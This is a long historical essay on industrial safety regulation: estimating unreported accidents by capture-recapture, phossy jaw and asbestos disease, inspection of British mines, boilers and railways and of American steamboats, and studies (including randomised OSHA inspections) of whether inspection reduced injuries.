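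The details of accidents were more useful for prevention than the totals. In 1902 the district inspector for East London attended four inquests into deaths from broken ropes and none into deaths from broken chains. He found that firms that took great care of their chains let anyone use the ropes. The inspectors' analysis of 1,588 accidents in the Port of London in 1922 had ninety sub-headings, including falls from ladders and slips on icy decks. It showed that dangerous habits caused many more accidents than defective machinery did.

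Deaths are still easier to count than non-fatal injuries. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* describes Britain's present injury reporting system as the key source on deaths at work, but under-reporting makes it less useful for other injuries.

### Estimating what nobody reported

The inspector who in 1896 wanted hospitals to report accidents was asking for a second list of them. With two lists, researchers can use capture-recapture, a method named for its use in counting wild animals, to estimate how many accidents both lists missed.

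Let N be the unknown total number of accidents. Employers report n1 of them, hospitals report n2, and m appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the share of hospital cases that employers also reported should be about the same as the share of all accidents that employers reported. That is, m/n2 is roughly n1/N, and so:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose employers report 400 accidents and hospitals report 300, with 200 on both lists. Employers reported two-thirds of the hospital cases, so they probably reported two-thirds of all accidents. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 200, or 600. The lists together contain 500 different accidents, which leaves about 100 that nobody reported.

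The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same workplaces and period, and use the same definition of an accident.
- Every entry is a real case, and clerks can tell when two entries describe the same one.
- Appearing on one list does not change an accident's chance of appearing on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every accident has the same chance of appearing.

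The last assumption often fails, because everyone is more likely to report a severed arm than a bruise. Suppose there are 100 serious accidents and 900 slight ones, and each list independently includes 90% of the serious accidents and 20% of the slight ones. Each list then has 270 entries, 117 of which appear on both, and the formula gives 623 accidents instead of 1,000. Estimating the serious and slight accidents separately gives the correct totals of 100 and 900. The estimate can also be too high, because m is too small if clerks fail to match entries for the same accident.

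The Act of 1895 in effect created two lists of lead poisoning cases, one from doctors and one from employers, whose overlap could be used to estimate the total number of cases. The lists were unlikely to be independent, since an employer might learn of the illness from the doctor's diagnosis, and that would make the estimate too low. Unconfirmed diagnoses would distort it further. The method also cannot detect a disease that neither doctors nor employers recognise, because its victims appear on neither list.

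### Phosphorus

Match factories used white (or yellow) phosphorus, whose fumes could kill the bone in the jaw. The disease, known as "phossy jaw", was notorious by 1888, when the women who made matches for Bryant and May went on strike. From 1896 the law required the firm to report each case.

Employers did not always report cases, even when the law required it. In 1898 the Home Office prosecuted Bryant and May for concealing a worker's death from phosphorus poisoning, according to *Progress in State Medicine*. The firm was convicted and had to pay £25 10s. The death was one of twelve unreported cases, so the penalty came to little more than £2 for each. Employers who reported a case risked an inquiry and possibly stricter rules, and such a small penalty did little to deter them from concealing it.

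The home secretary put cases of necrosis at 1.07% of the 1,701 people in the dangerous processes, or about 18. If his figure left out the twelve concealed cases, the true rate was about two-thirds higher.

Concealment made the disease look rarer, but it cannot explain most of the delay before a ban, because people had long known that phosphorus was dangerous. Much of the argument was about whether manufacturers could do without it. In 1898 French state engineers reportedly had a safe formula for strike-anywhere matches but kept it secret, and the Belgian government was offering 50,000 francs for one. The Home Office sent two experts to study factories abroad. One, Thomas Oliver, attributed the lower rate of illness in French works to better management and strict medical and dental examinations. In 1906 an international convention at Berne agreed to prohibit white phosphorus in matches, and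 Parliament passed a ban in 1908, ten years after the conviction and twenty years after the strike.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, who had studied lead and pregnancy, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. Parliament had just created a system for reporting industrial disease, with a medical inspector to run it, but there were no rules on asbestos dust until 1931.

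Doctors had no duty to report lung disease from asbestos, because the Act of 1895 did not list it. When Parliament extended workmen's compensation to six industrial diseases in 1906, it left out asbestos disease too, so sick workers could not make claims that might have drawn attention to it. A disease was unlikely to be listed until somebody had shown that it was common, and nobody was collecting the cases needed to show this while it was unlisted.

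The disease made the problem worse because it develops over many years. Asbestos scars the lungs, and the resulting breathlessness and cough are easy to mistake for bronchitis or tuberculosis. By the time workers fell ill, many had left the trade, and their doctors might not have known they had ever worked in it. Accident notices linked an injury to a machine within a day or two, but there was no equivalent for a death in the 1920s from dust breathed in before the First World War.

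E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, an engineering inspector, looked for the disease instead of waiting for notices. In 1928 and 1929 Merewether examined 363 asbestos workers and grouped them by length of service, while Price studied the machinery and ways of controlling the dust. Merewether found scarring of the lungs in 95 of the workers, or 26%. None of those with less than five years in the trade had it, but 17 of the 21 with twenty years or more did. The steady increase with length of service was strong evidence that the dust was to blame. The survey covered only people still at work, so it missed anyone whom the disease had already forced out or killed, and the true toll was probably higher.

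Merewether and Price published their report in 1930, and the government made regulations the next year. The recognition lag had lasted about 32 years and the decision lag one. But Eves describes the 1931 rules as practically unenforceable and limited to a few dusty processes, and believes they led to only one successful prosecution. The government did not replace them until 1969, by which time doctors had also linked blue asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after a worker last breathed the dust.

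## Mines, boilers, steamboats and railways compared

Nineteenth-century governments faced new dangers besides textile machinery, including coal mine explosions, burst boilers and train collisions, and they dealt with each differently. Until 1850, British coal mines had a single inspector, who stayed on the surface. Other inspectors then began to go underground. Railway inspectors, first appointed in 1840, could rarely give orders. American steamboat inspectors had no fixed standards to apply, and British factory boilers had no government inspectors of their own. Comparing these cases gives a rough idea of what inspectors could achieve and what powers they needed.

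### Coal mines

On 3 February 1675 firedamp, the miners' name for the explosive gas in coal seams, caught fire at Mostyn in north Wales, threw some of the men fifteen yards and destroyed the winding machinery at the surface. Boyd, in *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), quotes a description from 1677 that he considers the first clear account of a colliery explosion.

Organised demands for safety came much later. On 25 May 1812, two explosions at Felling, near Gateshead, killed 92 of the 122 men and boys in the mine. Maddison (2020), in *The subject of Government inspection of collieries*, describes how a society formed at Sunderland the next year to study such explosions and criticised the lack of inquests into colliery deaths. People increasingly proposed government inspectors, but engineers disagreed about their role. George Stephenson wanted inspectors to have the power to stop work at a colliery,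 while John Buddle wanted only occasional visits by advisers. A select committee considered mine safety in 1835, but no law followed.

The inquiry that did produce a law was the royal commission on working children not covered by the Factory Acts, which Lord Ashley asked the Commons for in August 1840. Two of its four members were the factory inspectors Leonard Horner and Robert Saunders. Horner had already publicised the harsh evidence that three colliers from Worsley in Lancashire gave to the factory commission of 1833. Kirby (1995), in *Aspects of the employment of children in the British coal-mining industry, 1800-1872*, thinks their experience was untypical, because they were almost certainly orphans and the Worsley seams were unusually difficult and wet. Still, the factory inspectorate had helped bring mining, which it did not inspect, to Parliament's attention.

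The commission sent more than twenty sub-commissioners to the coalfields. In West Yorkshire, Samuel Scriven dressed in flannel, clogs and knee-caps to question children underground. In the north-east, John Leifchild had to study the miners' dialect before he could write down their answers. Employers' written returns were less useful, and in Lancashire only 56 of 185 collieries supplied the ages of their workers. Questioning people on site could expose a false answer immediately. A landowner's agent in the Midlands told one sub-commissioner that he thought a mine had no children under ten or eleven. A collier standing with them then said that his own boy was only a little over four.

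The witnesses did not testify on oath, and the printed report contained mistakes. It said that a master had given a boy a black eye by throwing a hundredweight at him. W. R. C. Stansfield told the Commons that, according to the minutes of evidence, the object was a "cut", a short stick that miners used to mark their tubs. A copyist had almost certainly misread the word as "cwt", the abbreviation for hundredweight. Stansfield could find the error because the commission had published its minutes as well as its conclusions.

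The commission's report, with its shocking pictures of women and children at work, reached the House of Lords on 3 May 1842. The Act received royal assent 99 days later and banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground. Of the 160 petitions to the Lords about the bill, 116 were against it. Most came from less mechanised coalfields, where children's work was still worth paying for, and only two came from Northumberland and Durham. Kirby argues that child labour in mining declined mainly because better equipment made it less useful. On that view, the commission sped up a change already under way in the more advanced mines.

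Lord Londonderry, a northern coal owner, led the opposition in the Lords. Heesom, in *The Northern Coal-Owners and the Opposition to the Coal Mines Act*, thinks historians have been too ready to attribute such opposition to simple self-interest. According to Boyd, Londonderry said he would tell an inspector to get down the pit as best he could, and "when you are down you may remain there". The Lords responded by requiring owners to provide the means of getting in and out. Section 3 of the *Mines and Collieries Act 1842* allowed inspectors to enter any mine by day or night, but left the home secretary to appoint them "if and when he shall think fit".

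The government appointed one man, Hugh Seymour Tremenheere, to cover about 2,000 mines. He had the legal right to go underground but stayed on the surface. Ashley had doubted that underground inspection would be safe if the colliers disliked its purpose. Tremenheere reported every year on compliance with the Act and on the condition of the mining population. His 1845 report covered violations in several parts of Scotland, according to the website Mining Villages.

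Ten years later the ban was still not working properly. *Notes on the Mining Districts*, an 1856 summary of Tremenheere's latest report, describes women working in South Wales collieries, some of them in men's clothes to avoid discovery. Employing boys under ten had become much more common. One manager refused to stop because "the other managers were allowing it", although the authorities had twice prosecuted offenders in his district at considerable expense. The ban had taken effect in March 1843, so enforcement lagged by at least twelve years.

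The Act of 1842 also did nothing to prevent explosions, as its opponent Peter Ainsworth pointed out at the time. UK Parliament describes the Coal Mines Inspection Act of 1850 as a response to the frequency of accidents. Its inspectors went underground, and according to Boyd they had the colliers' support. In 1855 Parliament set general safety rules for all coal mines, including one on ventilation.

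### Factory boilers

Boilers killed people in buildings that factory inspectors visited, but the Factory Acts did not cover boilers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes an inspector who described a fatal explosion in 1851 as something "to which the Inspector's authority does not reach".

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, engineers began using pressures above 30. Many owners did not understand the new boilers, and some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Recorded deaths from boiler explosions rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording explains some of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the total power of the country's stationary engines. Between 1863 and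 1868 boilers killed 390 people, compared with 244 passengers killed on the railways.

Until the 1880s only coroners investigated boiler explosions, and only when somebody had died. Their juries rarely understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1869 an Oxford jury recommended a scientific investigation, but the coroner had no authority to pay for one. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, which already investigated railway accidents, each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility.

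In 1851 the engineer Sir William Fairbairn proposed that an association, under either the local authorities or the government, should keep registers of boilers and their safety. By 1853 he had ruled out government intervention. In January 1855 he founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, with 271 members. They paid thirty shillings a year for each boiler, and the association's inspectors gave advice but no orders. Fairbairn said one of its purposes was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

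At first the association refused to insure boilers because it thought insurance would make owners careless. After commercial insurers took much of its business, it agreed in 1864 to accept financial liability if a boiler it had inspected exploded. But owners often took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the insurer sometimes did not inspect the boiler at all. If an inspector did find a dangerous boiler, the company could only refuse to renew the policy. The chairman of one company knew of boilers that owners kept using after the company had rejected them, sometimes with disastrous results.

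Private inspection covered fewer than 20,000 of the estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870. The inspected boilers had a good safety record, but a witness suggested that the owners who paid for inspection would have looked after their boilers anyway. Their record is therefore not evidence of how many explosions inspection prevented.

A select committee studied boiler explosions in 1870 and 1871. Its chairman, John Hick, was on the Manchester association's committee, and nine members represented Lancashire constituencies. Witnesses proposed four kinds of compulsory inspection, as well as a voluntary system with legal penalties for owners whose boilers exploded. The committee rejected compulsion because it thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify it, and feared that owners would take less care if someone else was responsible for safety.

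Bartrip shows that owners seldom paid for the damage, which weakens the argument about responsibility. Few injured workers could afford to sue, and the courts usually rejected a claim if a fellow worker had been at fault. The committee recognised this problem and recommended changing the law on fellow workers. It also proposed investigating every explosion and requiring the owner of a burst boiler to prove that the cause was beyond his control.

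Parliament adopted little of this apart from the investigations. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required each explosion to be reported to the Board of Trade, which could then order an inquiry. Its sponsor, Hugh Mason, was president of the Manchester association. The Act did not provide for inspection, although an assistant factory inspector named Walker had urged it repeatedly in his reports in the 1870s. The trade unions wanted boiler attendants to hold certificates, but the Act did not require this either. General rules for factory boilers, including regular examination, came only with the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901.

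Deaths were already falling before the Act. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s, 51 from 1878 to 1881, and 29 from 1883 to 1885. Recorded explosions fell much less, from about 42 a year before the Act to 39 afterwards, but the new duty to report them may have hidden a larger fall. Manufacturers had begun using mild steel in 1865 and machine riveting in the 1870s. Bartrip lists these among the possible reasons for the improvement, along with private inspection and better medical care, but cannot say how much each contributed.

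### American steamboats

The United States required inspection of steamboats much earlier. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at once, and about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or disappeared. Congress passed its first Steamboat Act 73 days later. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of what early safety laws can teach AI regulators, explains why the act failed.

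The Act of 1838 required steamboat owners to obtain a licence from an inspector appointed by a federal district judge. The inspector had to check that the hull was sound and the boilers were safe, but the law did not define either term. A boat also had to carry "suitable" lifeboats. The judges had no special knowledge of steamboats, and anyone with a financial interest in building them was ineligible to be an inspector. This left few qualified candidates, since many of the people who understood steamboats had money in the business. Because no central authority supervised the inspectors, some were lenient and others severe.

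At least seventy people died in the wreck of the Henry Clay on the Hudson River on 28 July 1852. The boat was carrying about 500 passengers and only two lifeboats while racing a competitor. Lindsey infers from the acquittal of the surviving officers that the boat was licensed. If so, an inspector had accepted two lifeboats as suitable for about 500 people.

Congress passed a new Act 33 days after the wreck. It listed the materials allowed for boilers and required inspectors to test each boiler with water under pressure and check its safety valves. Pilots and engineers needed licences for the first time. Such detailed rules are unlikely to have been drafted from scratch in a month, so the wreck probably hastened a measure that was already well advanced.

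Enforcement still depended on local officials. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps, and probably more than 1,700 died. The boat was grossly overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch it without more extensive work but gave in to pressure from the crew. Lindsey blames the disaster mainly on corruption and lax enforcement of existing rules.

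In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, with uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to limit passenger numbers. Lindsey argues that because of this central authority, no further major overhaul was needed. That may be right, but Lindsey gives no accident rates from before and after 1871, and cites a book published in 1846 for accidents that happened after 1852. The case against the Act of 1838 is much better supported, because there was clearly both vague wording in the Act and a shortage of qualified inspectors.

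### British railways

Britain had railway inspectors by 1840, only ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. They examined new lines, and from 1842 the Board of Trade could postpone the opening of any line they considered unsafe. They also investigated accidents and published their findings. After a line opened, they could recommend safety equipment but could not make the company install it.

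Railway inspectors recommended continuous brakes, which work on every carriage of a train at once. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) describes how the companies repeatedly promised to fit them voluntarily. The government accepted these promises until June 1889, when part of an excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh and hit another train, killing 78 people and injuring 260. Within three months, an Act made continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains, along with other safety measures. The inspectors had already worked out what needed to be done, and the crash gave Parliament a reason to require it.

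Railway workers waited longer than passengers for safety rules. The Act of 1840 required companies to report accidents that caused injuries, but some sent in no figures, and the rest seem to have counted only passengers. Parliament tried to correct this in 1871. In 1899 the official returns recorded 582 railway workers killed and 15,584 injured, and more injuries probably went unreported. The deaths were more than seven times the number of passengers killed in the Armagh crash, but they were spread across many separate accidents. In 1900 Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to make safety rules for railway work, and the first rules followed in 1902.

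Even one of the inspectors, Sir Francis Marindin, had doubts about this power. He told a royal commission in 1899 that it would take responsibility away from the companies. His evidence does not fit MacDonagh's model of government growth, in which officials learn from experience and demand more authority. The companies started a safety campaign for their workers in 1913, when they feared more legislation. A government committee appointed in May 1914 to consider new laws never reported because of the war. Parliament passed no further laws specifically for the safety of railway workers between the wars.

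### The dates compared

| Technology | Early documented harm | Official inquiry | First safety law | First inspectors | First binding technical rule on a main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile mills | 1784, Radcliffe fever | 1816, Parliament | 1802 | 1833 | 1844, fencing |
| British coal mines | 1675, Mostyn explosion | 1835 | 1842 for women and children; 1850 for accidents | 1843 on the surface; 1850 underground | 1855, ventilation |
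| British factory boilers | 1800s, first recorded deaths | 1870 | 1882 | None of their own | 1901, safety valves and examinations |
| American steamboats | 1816, explosion of the Washington | 1830s, boiler tests for the Treasury | 1838 | 1838 | 1852, boiler materials and tests |
| British railways | 1830, fatal accident at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester | 1839 | 1840 | 1840 | 1889, brakes and signalling |

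The total lag depends heavily on the starting date. For mines, the first general rules on ventilation came 180 years after the Mostyn explosion but 43 years after the Felling disaster. Felling is the fairer starting point for comparison with railways and steamboats, because gas explosions in the seventeenth century were a local hazard of a much smaller industry.

The interval between the appointment of inspectors and the first binding technical rule is easier to measure. It was five years for mines, counting from the appointment of underground inspectors, 11 for textile mills, 14 for steamboats and 49 for railways. Appointing inspectors therefore did not guarantee quick rules. The railway inspectors were experts and published their findings, but the railway companies had many representatives in Parliament and could promise voluntary improvements. In the coalfields, by contrast, miners campaigned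 for more inspection.

The power to compel was of little use without a clear standard. An American inspector in 1840 could refuse a licence to a dangerous steamboat, but the law did not define "dangerous". A British railway inspector in 1880 knew exactly which brakes he wanted but could not order a company to fit them. Tremenheere had a clear rule to enforce, but he was solely responsible for about 2,000 mines and did not visit the places where the children worked.

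Disasters could shorten the decision lag. New laws followed the Moselle, Henry Clay and Armagh disasters within three months. But the explosion of the Sultana, the deadliest of these accidents, came almost six years before the Act of 1871. In Britain, Parliament passed no mines Act for thirty years after Felling, and a boiler explosion that killed 29 people in 1862 led to no law. Looking only at disasters that came just before a new law therefore overestimates the influence of disasters. The speed of the response also made little difference to its quality, since the Acts of 1838 and 1852 both quickly followed disasters, but the first was vague and the second was detailed.

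Bartrip uses boilers to question MacDonagh's idea that reform begins when people find some evil intolerable. Boiler explosions killed hundreds of people in the 1850s and 1860s without producing a law. A defender of MacDonagh could reply that the public must not have found the explosions intolerable, since it put up with them. But as MacDonagh's critic Hart objected, no evidence could count against a theory defended in this way.

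Private inspection probably prevented some boiler explosions, but it reached fewer than one boiler in five, and the inspectors could not shut the worst ones. Bartrip thinks the Manchester association almost certainly delayed government intervention. That delay would have led to more deaths only if government inspectors had done better than private ones, and the example of the steamboat inspectors of 1838 shows that they might not have.

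Five cases are too few to separate the possible causes. The technologies differed not only in how governments inspected them but also in the power of their owners, the wealth of their victims and the availability of a practical remedy. The railways offer a slightly better comparison, because passengers and workers faced the same companies and the same Board of Trade. Passengers got compulsory brakes in 1889, while workers got their first safety rules thirteen years later, so the difference cannot be due simply to whether there were inspectors. Boiler deaths began to fall more than ten years before the Act of 1882, when the government did not inspect factory boilers, so a fall in accidents in an inspected industry does not prove that its inspectors were responsible.

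## Studies of whether inspection changed behaviour

Historians have read inspectors' papers and court returns, and economists have compared mills, trades and years, to separate the effect of inspectors from the effects of better machinery, a slump in trade or careless record-keeping. Some regulators have chosen workplaces to inspect by lottery, so researchers now also have a stronger method.

The studies address three questions: whether inspection changes what employers do, whether it speeds up new law, and whether its benefits justify its costs. Choosing workplaces for inspection by lottery is a good way to test the effect on employers' conduct, and it provides some of the figures needed to weigh costs. It cannot show whether inspection speeds up legislation, because the same law applies to inspected and uninspected workplaces. Historians can use archives to trace a complaint from an inspector's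 report into an Act, as with relays, but archives rarely show how mill owners would have behaved without inspection.

### Why inspectors seldom prosecuted

The early factory inspectors took only a small share of known offences to court. The sociologist W. G. Carson, in *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979), argued that offences were too common among respectable mill owners for the authorities to treat them as ordinary crimes, because prosecuting every offender would have meant charging much of the manufacturing class. Inspectors therefore came to see most violations as a normal part of running a mill, and reserved prosecution for owners who seemed to break the law deliberately.

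Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied in 1980 that minimal prosecution was a sensible use of scarce resources. An inspector who spent a day in court over one mill could not visit others that day, whereas a warning took almost no time. If most owners corrected faults when inspectors pointed them out, inspectors could protect more workers by persuading than by prosecuting.

A low number of prosecutions could result from scarce resources or from an inspector's own view of the offences. Stuart avoided the courts in Scotland, while Horner was readier to use them in Lancashire, although their staffs were equally small. Scarce resources cannot explain that difference, so the inspectors' views must have mattered too.

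Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*, tested the argument about resources in Ontario, whose Factories' Act took effect in 1886. An employer who kept a factory in a dangerous state faced a fine of up to $500 or a year in prison. Inspectors could enter without a warrant, question anyone they found and demand the registers. They rarely prosecuted, and most of those who cared about enforcement relied on persuasion.

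Tucker agrees that the Ontario government gave its inspectors far too little money, but thinks their beliefs also mattered. Some inspectors thought that careless workers caused most accidents, that employers took their responsibilities seriously, and that both sides had the same interest in safety. They accepted whatever practices were normal in a trade, even plainly dangerous ones. Their persuasion could therefore improve an unusually bad factory, but could not remove a hazard that every factory shared.

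The weak point in Tucker's case is the lack of figures on harm. He notes that nobody had tried to estimate how many Ontario workers had died or been injured because of their work over the previous century. He therefore bases his conclusion that persuasion failed on the standards inspectors applied, not on a count of injuries.

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, when honest inspectors share the owners' idea of what is normal. Such inspectors are not corrupt under the definition Cawood uses, which is the abuse of a public role for private benefit. Tucker's inspectors fit this milder form of capture.

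Cawood thinks the British Factory Office moved in the opposite direction, as its officials developed an ethic of public service. He suggests that this internal reform may have been as significant as the 1853 Northcote-Trevelyan report on the civil service. The mill owners' request to dismiss Horner also counts against complete capture, because they would have had little reason to remove an inspector who served their interests.

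Persuasion also takes time, and inspectors did not always spend enough of it. *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety* (Almond and Esbester, 2017) reports that a government committee under Lord Robens, which reviewed British safety law in 1972, found that inspections were often brief, superficial and unproductive.

### What a conviction rate can show

A. E. Peacock argued in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55* (1984) that the inspectors did well in court. Most of their prosecutions ended in conviction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hostile magistrates made the law useless. The *Economic History Review* published three responses. Bartrip (1985), in *Success or failure?*, questioned whether the conviction record amounted to success. Nardinelli (1985), in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, suggested an explanation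 for the record. Peacock (1985), in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, asked whether the participants agreed more than they realised.

An inspectorate can have a high conviction rate and still enforce the law weakly, because inspectors decide which cases reach the court. Suppose an inspector knows of 100 offences but has strong evidence for only 20. If he prosecutes those 20 and wins 18, his conviction rate is 90%. If he prosecutes all 100 and wins the same 18 plus a quarter of the other 80, the rate drops to 38%, but more than twice as many offenders are fined. After the Ashworth case of 1840, in which magistrates accepted the proof but still acquitted, any inspector would have had reason to choose his cases carefully.

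Fines matter as much as convictions. Let g be what an owner gains from an offence, F the fine, and p the chance that he has to pay it. An owner who cares only about money obeys the law if:

p × F > g

The chance p is the product of the chances of discovery, prosecution and conviction. If inspectors discover one offence in ten, prosecute one in five of those and win nine cases in ten, p is 1.8%, and the fine would have to be about 56 times the gain to deter the offence. Raising the conviction rate from 90% to 100% would increase p only to 2%, while prosecuting every discovered offence would increase it to 9%. The usual fine at Rochdale was a sovereign, so even certain punishment would have deterred only offences worth less than a pound.

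Owners had other reasons to obey. Some agreed with the law, some disliked appearing in court, and some did not want to quarrel with an official who would visit again. These motives explain how persuasion could have worked, but court returns do not measure them.

### Steam mills and water mills

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that the Act of 1833 favoured large steam mills over water mills. Water mills relied more on children, so a nine-hour limit for children cost them more. They also ran longer days to make up time lost when the water was too low, which a fixed limit made harder. On this view, the Act was partly a way for one group of manufacturers to raise the costs of another.

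The commissioners of 1833 had made a similar point, explaining that owners who wanted inspectors hoped to shorten their competitors' hours. But a law can hurt one group without having been designed by its rivals. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes the small mills and water mills as the worst in every respect. It traces the worst treatment of children to irregular work, in which they had to keep pace with men who alternated between idleness and long extra hours. Any law aimed at the worst conditions would have mainly affected these mills, whoever wrote it.

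The same history says that water mills were already dying out in 1833, so steam owners would have had less need of a law to defeat them. But it also says that the contest was still undecided and that manufacturers long thought water power cheaper, so an owner who had paid for a steam engine could still have worried about rivals who used water power.

Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, found a further division among cotton manufacturers. Some used throstles, which spun continuously, and others used mules, which spun intermittently, so shorter hours affected their costs differently. The two sides gave Parliament conflicting evidence about profits, and Toms and Shepherd compared that evidence with the business accounts of the leading participants. Both sides had chosen assumptions about costs that suited their case.

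The effect of a shorter working day on a mill's profit depends on how much of its costs are assumed to be fixed. Suppose a mill working twelve-hour days sells £100 of yarn a week and has costs of £90, leaving a profit of £10. If £50 of the costs are fixed and £40 vary with output, cutting the day to ten hours reduces sales to £83, variable costs to £33 and profit to zero. If only £20 is fixed and £70 varies, the same cut leaves a profit of £5. An opponent of reform could use the first set of assumptions and a supporter the second, and both would state the total costs correctly.

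Toms and Shepherd conclude that reform succeeded when a workers' movement found allies among the owners, who could counter other owners' figures with their own. Their explanation is more convincing than one based on owners' interests alone, because it allows for the mass campaign, which is hard to explain on Marvel's argument. It also fits the fact that inspectors had more success with relays than with fencing.

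### Was child labour falling anyway?

Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, argued that the Acts deserve less credit than historians had given them, because child labour was already falling for other reasons, including the spread of steam power. Figures from particular districts and factories suggest that in 1835 the proportion of workers who were children was 50% to 200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. Nardinelli took the lower figure, which gives about 14% in steam mills and 21% in water mills.

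Children under thirteen then made up about 16% of all textile workers. If every water mill had switched to steam and hired like the existing steam mills, that share would have fallen to 14% even without inspection. In Manchester, where steam dominated, children were 11% of the workforce. If the switch had brought all mills to Manchester's level, it would have removed nearly a third of child workers. New machines such as the self-acting mule, which needed less skilled attention, may also have reduced child employment.

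The timing of enforcement helps separate the Act's effect from these trends. Nardinelli points out that enforcement began only after the 1835 factory census was complete. Any change between the 1833 and 1835 returns must therefore have had another cause. Later returns combine the effect of inspection with that of the continuing spread of steam.

Nardinelli defended the early returns by arguing that owners had little reason to under-report the children they employed. A trade that seemed to depend on children could expect lighter regulation, and silk, which employed the largest proportion, was exempt from most of the rules. This argument is persuasive for an industry as a whole, but once enforcement began, an individual owner had good reason to describe a twelve-year-old as thirteen, so the later figures are less reliable than the earlier ones. The evidence on children's heights suggests that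 owners did not do this often enough to distort the later figures badly.

Nardinelli also records a change in child employment that the law clearly did cause. An Act of 1874 raised the age range for child workers from 8–12 to 10–13, but exempted children who had started before 1875. Many children then entered the mills early to avoid the new rule, and child employment rose unusually fast that year. The rush is good evidence that by the 1870s people expected the law to be enforced, because families who thought they could ignore it would not have hurried.

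Other trades might show what would have happened without inspection, but only for the years before Parliament extended the Factory Acts beyond textiles. In the 1840s few laws restricted children's work in those trades, apart from the Mines Act of 1842, which Nardinelli considers far less restrictive than the Factory Acts. By 1881 the census recorded hardly any workers aged five to nine in any trade, but by then there was no uninspected group left to compare.

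Nardinelli's argument is strongest against the claim that the Acts ended child labour. It applies less to children who stayed in the mills. For them the main change was a nine-hour day and later a half-day, and the number of child workers does not show whether mills kept to those hours.

Bartrip and Fenn (1988), in *Factory fatalities and regulation in Britain, 1878-1913*, studied deaths rather than child workers. Deaths were a sensible measure because employers had to report them throughout those years, while Parliament kept changing which other injuries counted. But national figures on deaths and enforcement are still hard to interpret. Inspectors go where people have died, so a bad year can produce both more deaths and more visits, which makes inspection look useless or even harmful. Safer machines and busier factories also change the number of deaths, regardless of inspection.

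### Inspection by lottery

American researchers faced the same difficulty in studying the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. Many of its inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Injuries usually fall after an exceptionally bad year, with or without an inspection, so comparing injuries before and after these inspections would overstate their effect. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would understate it, because inspectors visit the more dangerous workplaces.

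Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, reports a study of these inspections by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industry and region. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees.

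The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. If injuries fell from ten a year to eight at inspected firms and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of inspection would be one fewer injury a year. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can look like an increase in accidents. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

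Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and compensation costs by 26%. These estimates imply that the average cost per injury fell by about 18%, so inspections probably prevented serious injuries more than minor ones. The improvement lasted at least five years. Over the period, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others went out of business, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" because the researchers did not know which firms had entered the inspection lottery and lost. The researchers instead compared the inspected firms with similar ones, some of which might have been selected for a visit that an inspector then decided not to make. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a serious bias unlikely.

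The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery for which they could identify the workplaces that were not selected. It covered 13,251 workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, over half of them in manufacturing, between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, selection for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years. Inspectors visited about 80% of the selected workplaces, where the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace.

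Arnold Ventures called this result highly suggestive but not strong evidence. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. Several older American studies found no relation between inspections and injuries, although Levine notes that none used random selection.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, gave a higher estimate for the federal programme of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, or 9%. The extra year explains only part of the difference. The 4% estimate also did not account for OSHA's inspections of 24% of the losing workplaces during the following three years. Winners were therefore only about 56 percentage points more likely than losers to be inspected, and dividing the 3% effect by 0.56 gives a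 little over 5%. This correction is rough because the losers' inspections came later and had less time to reduce injuries.

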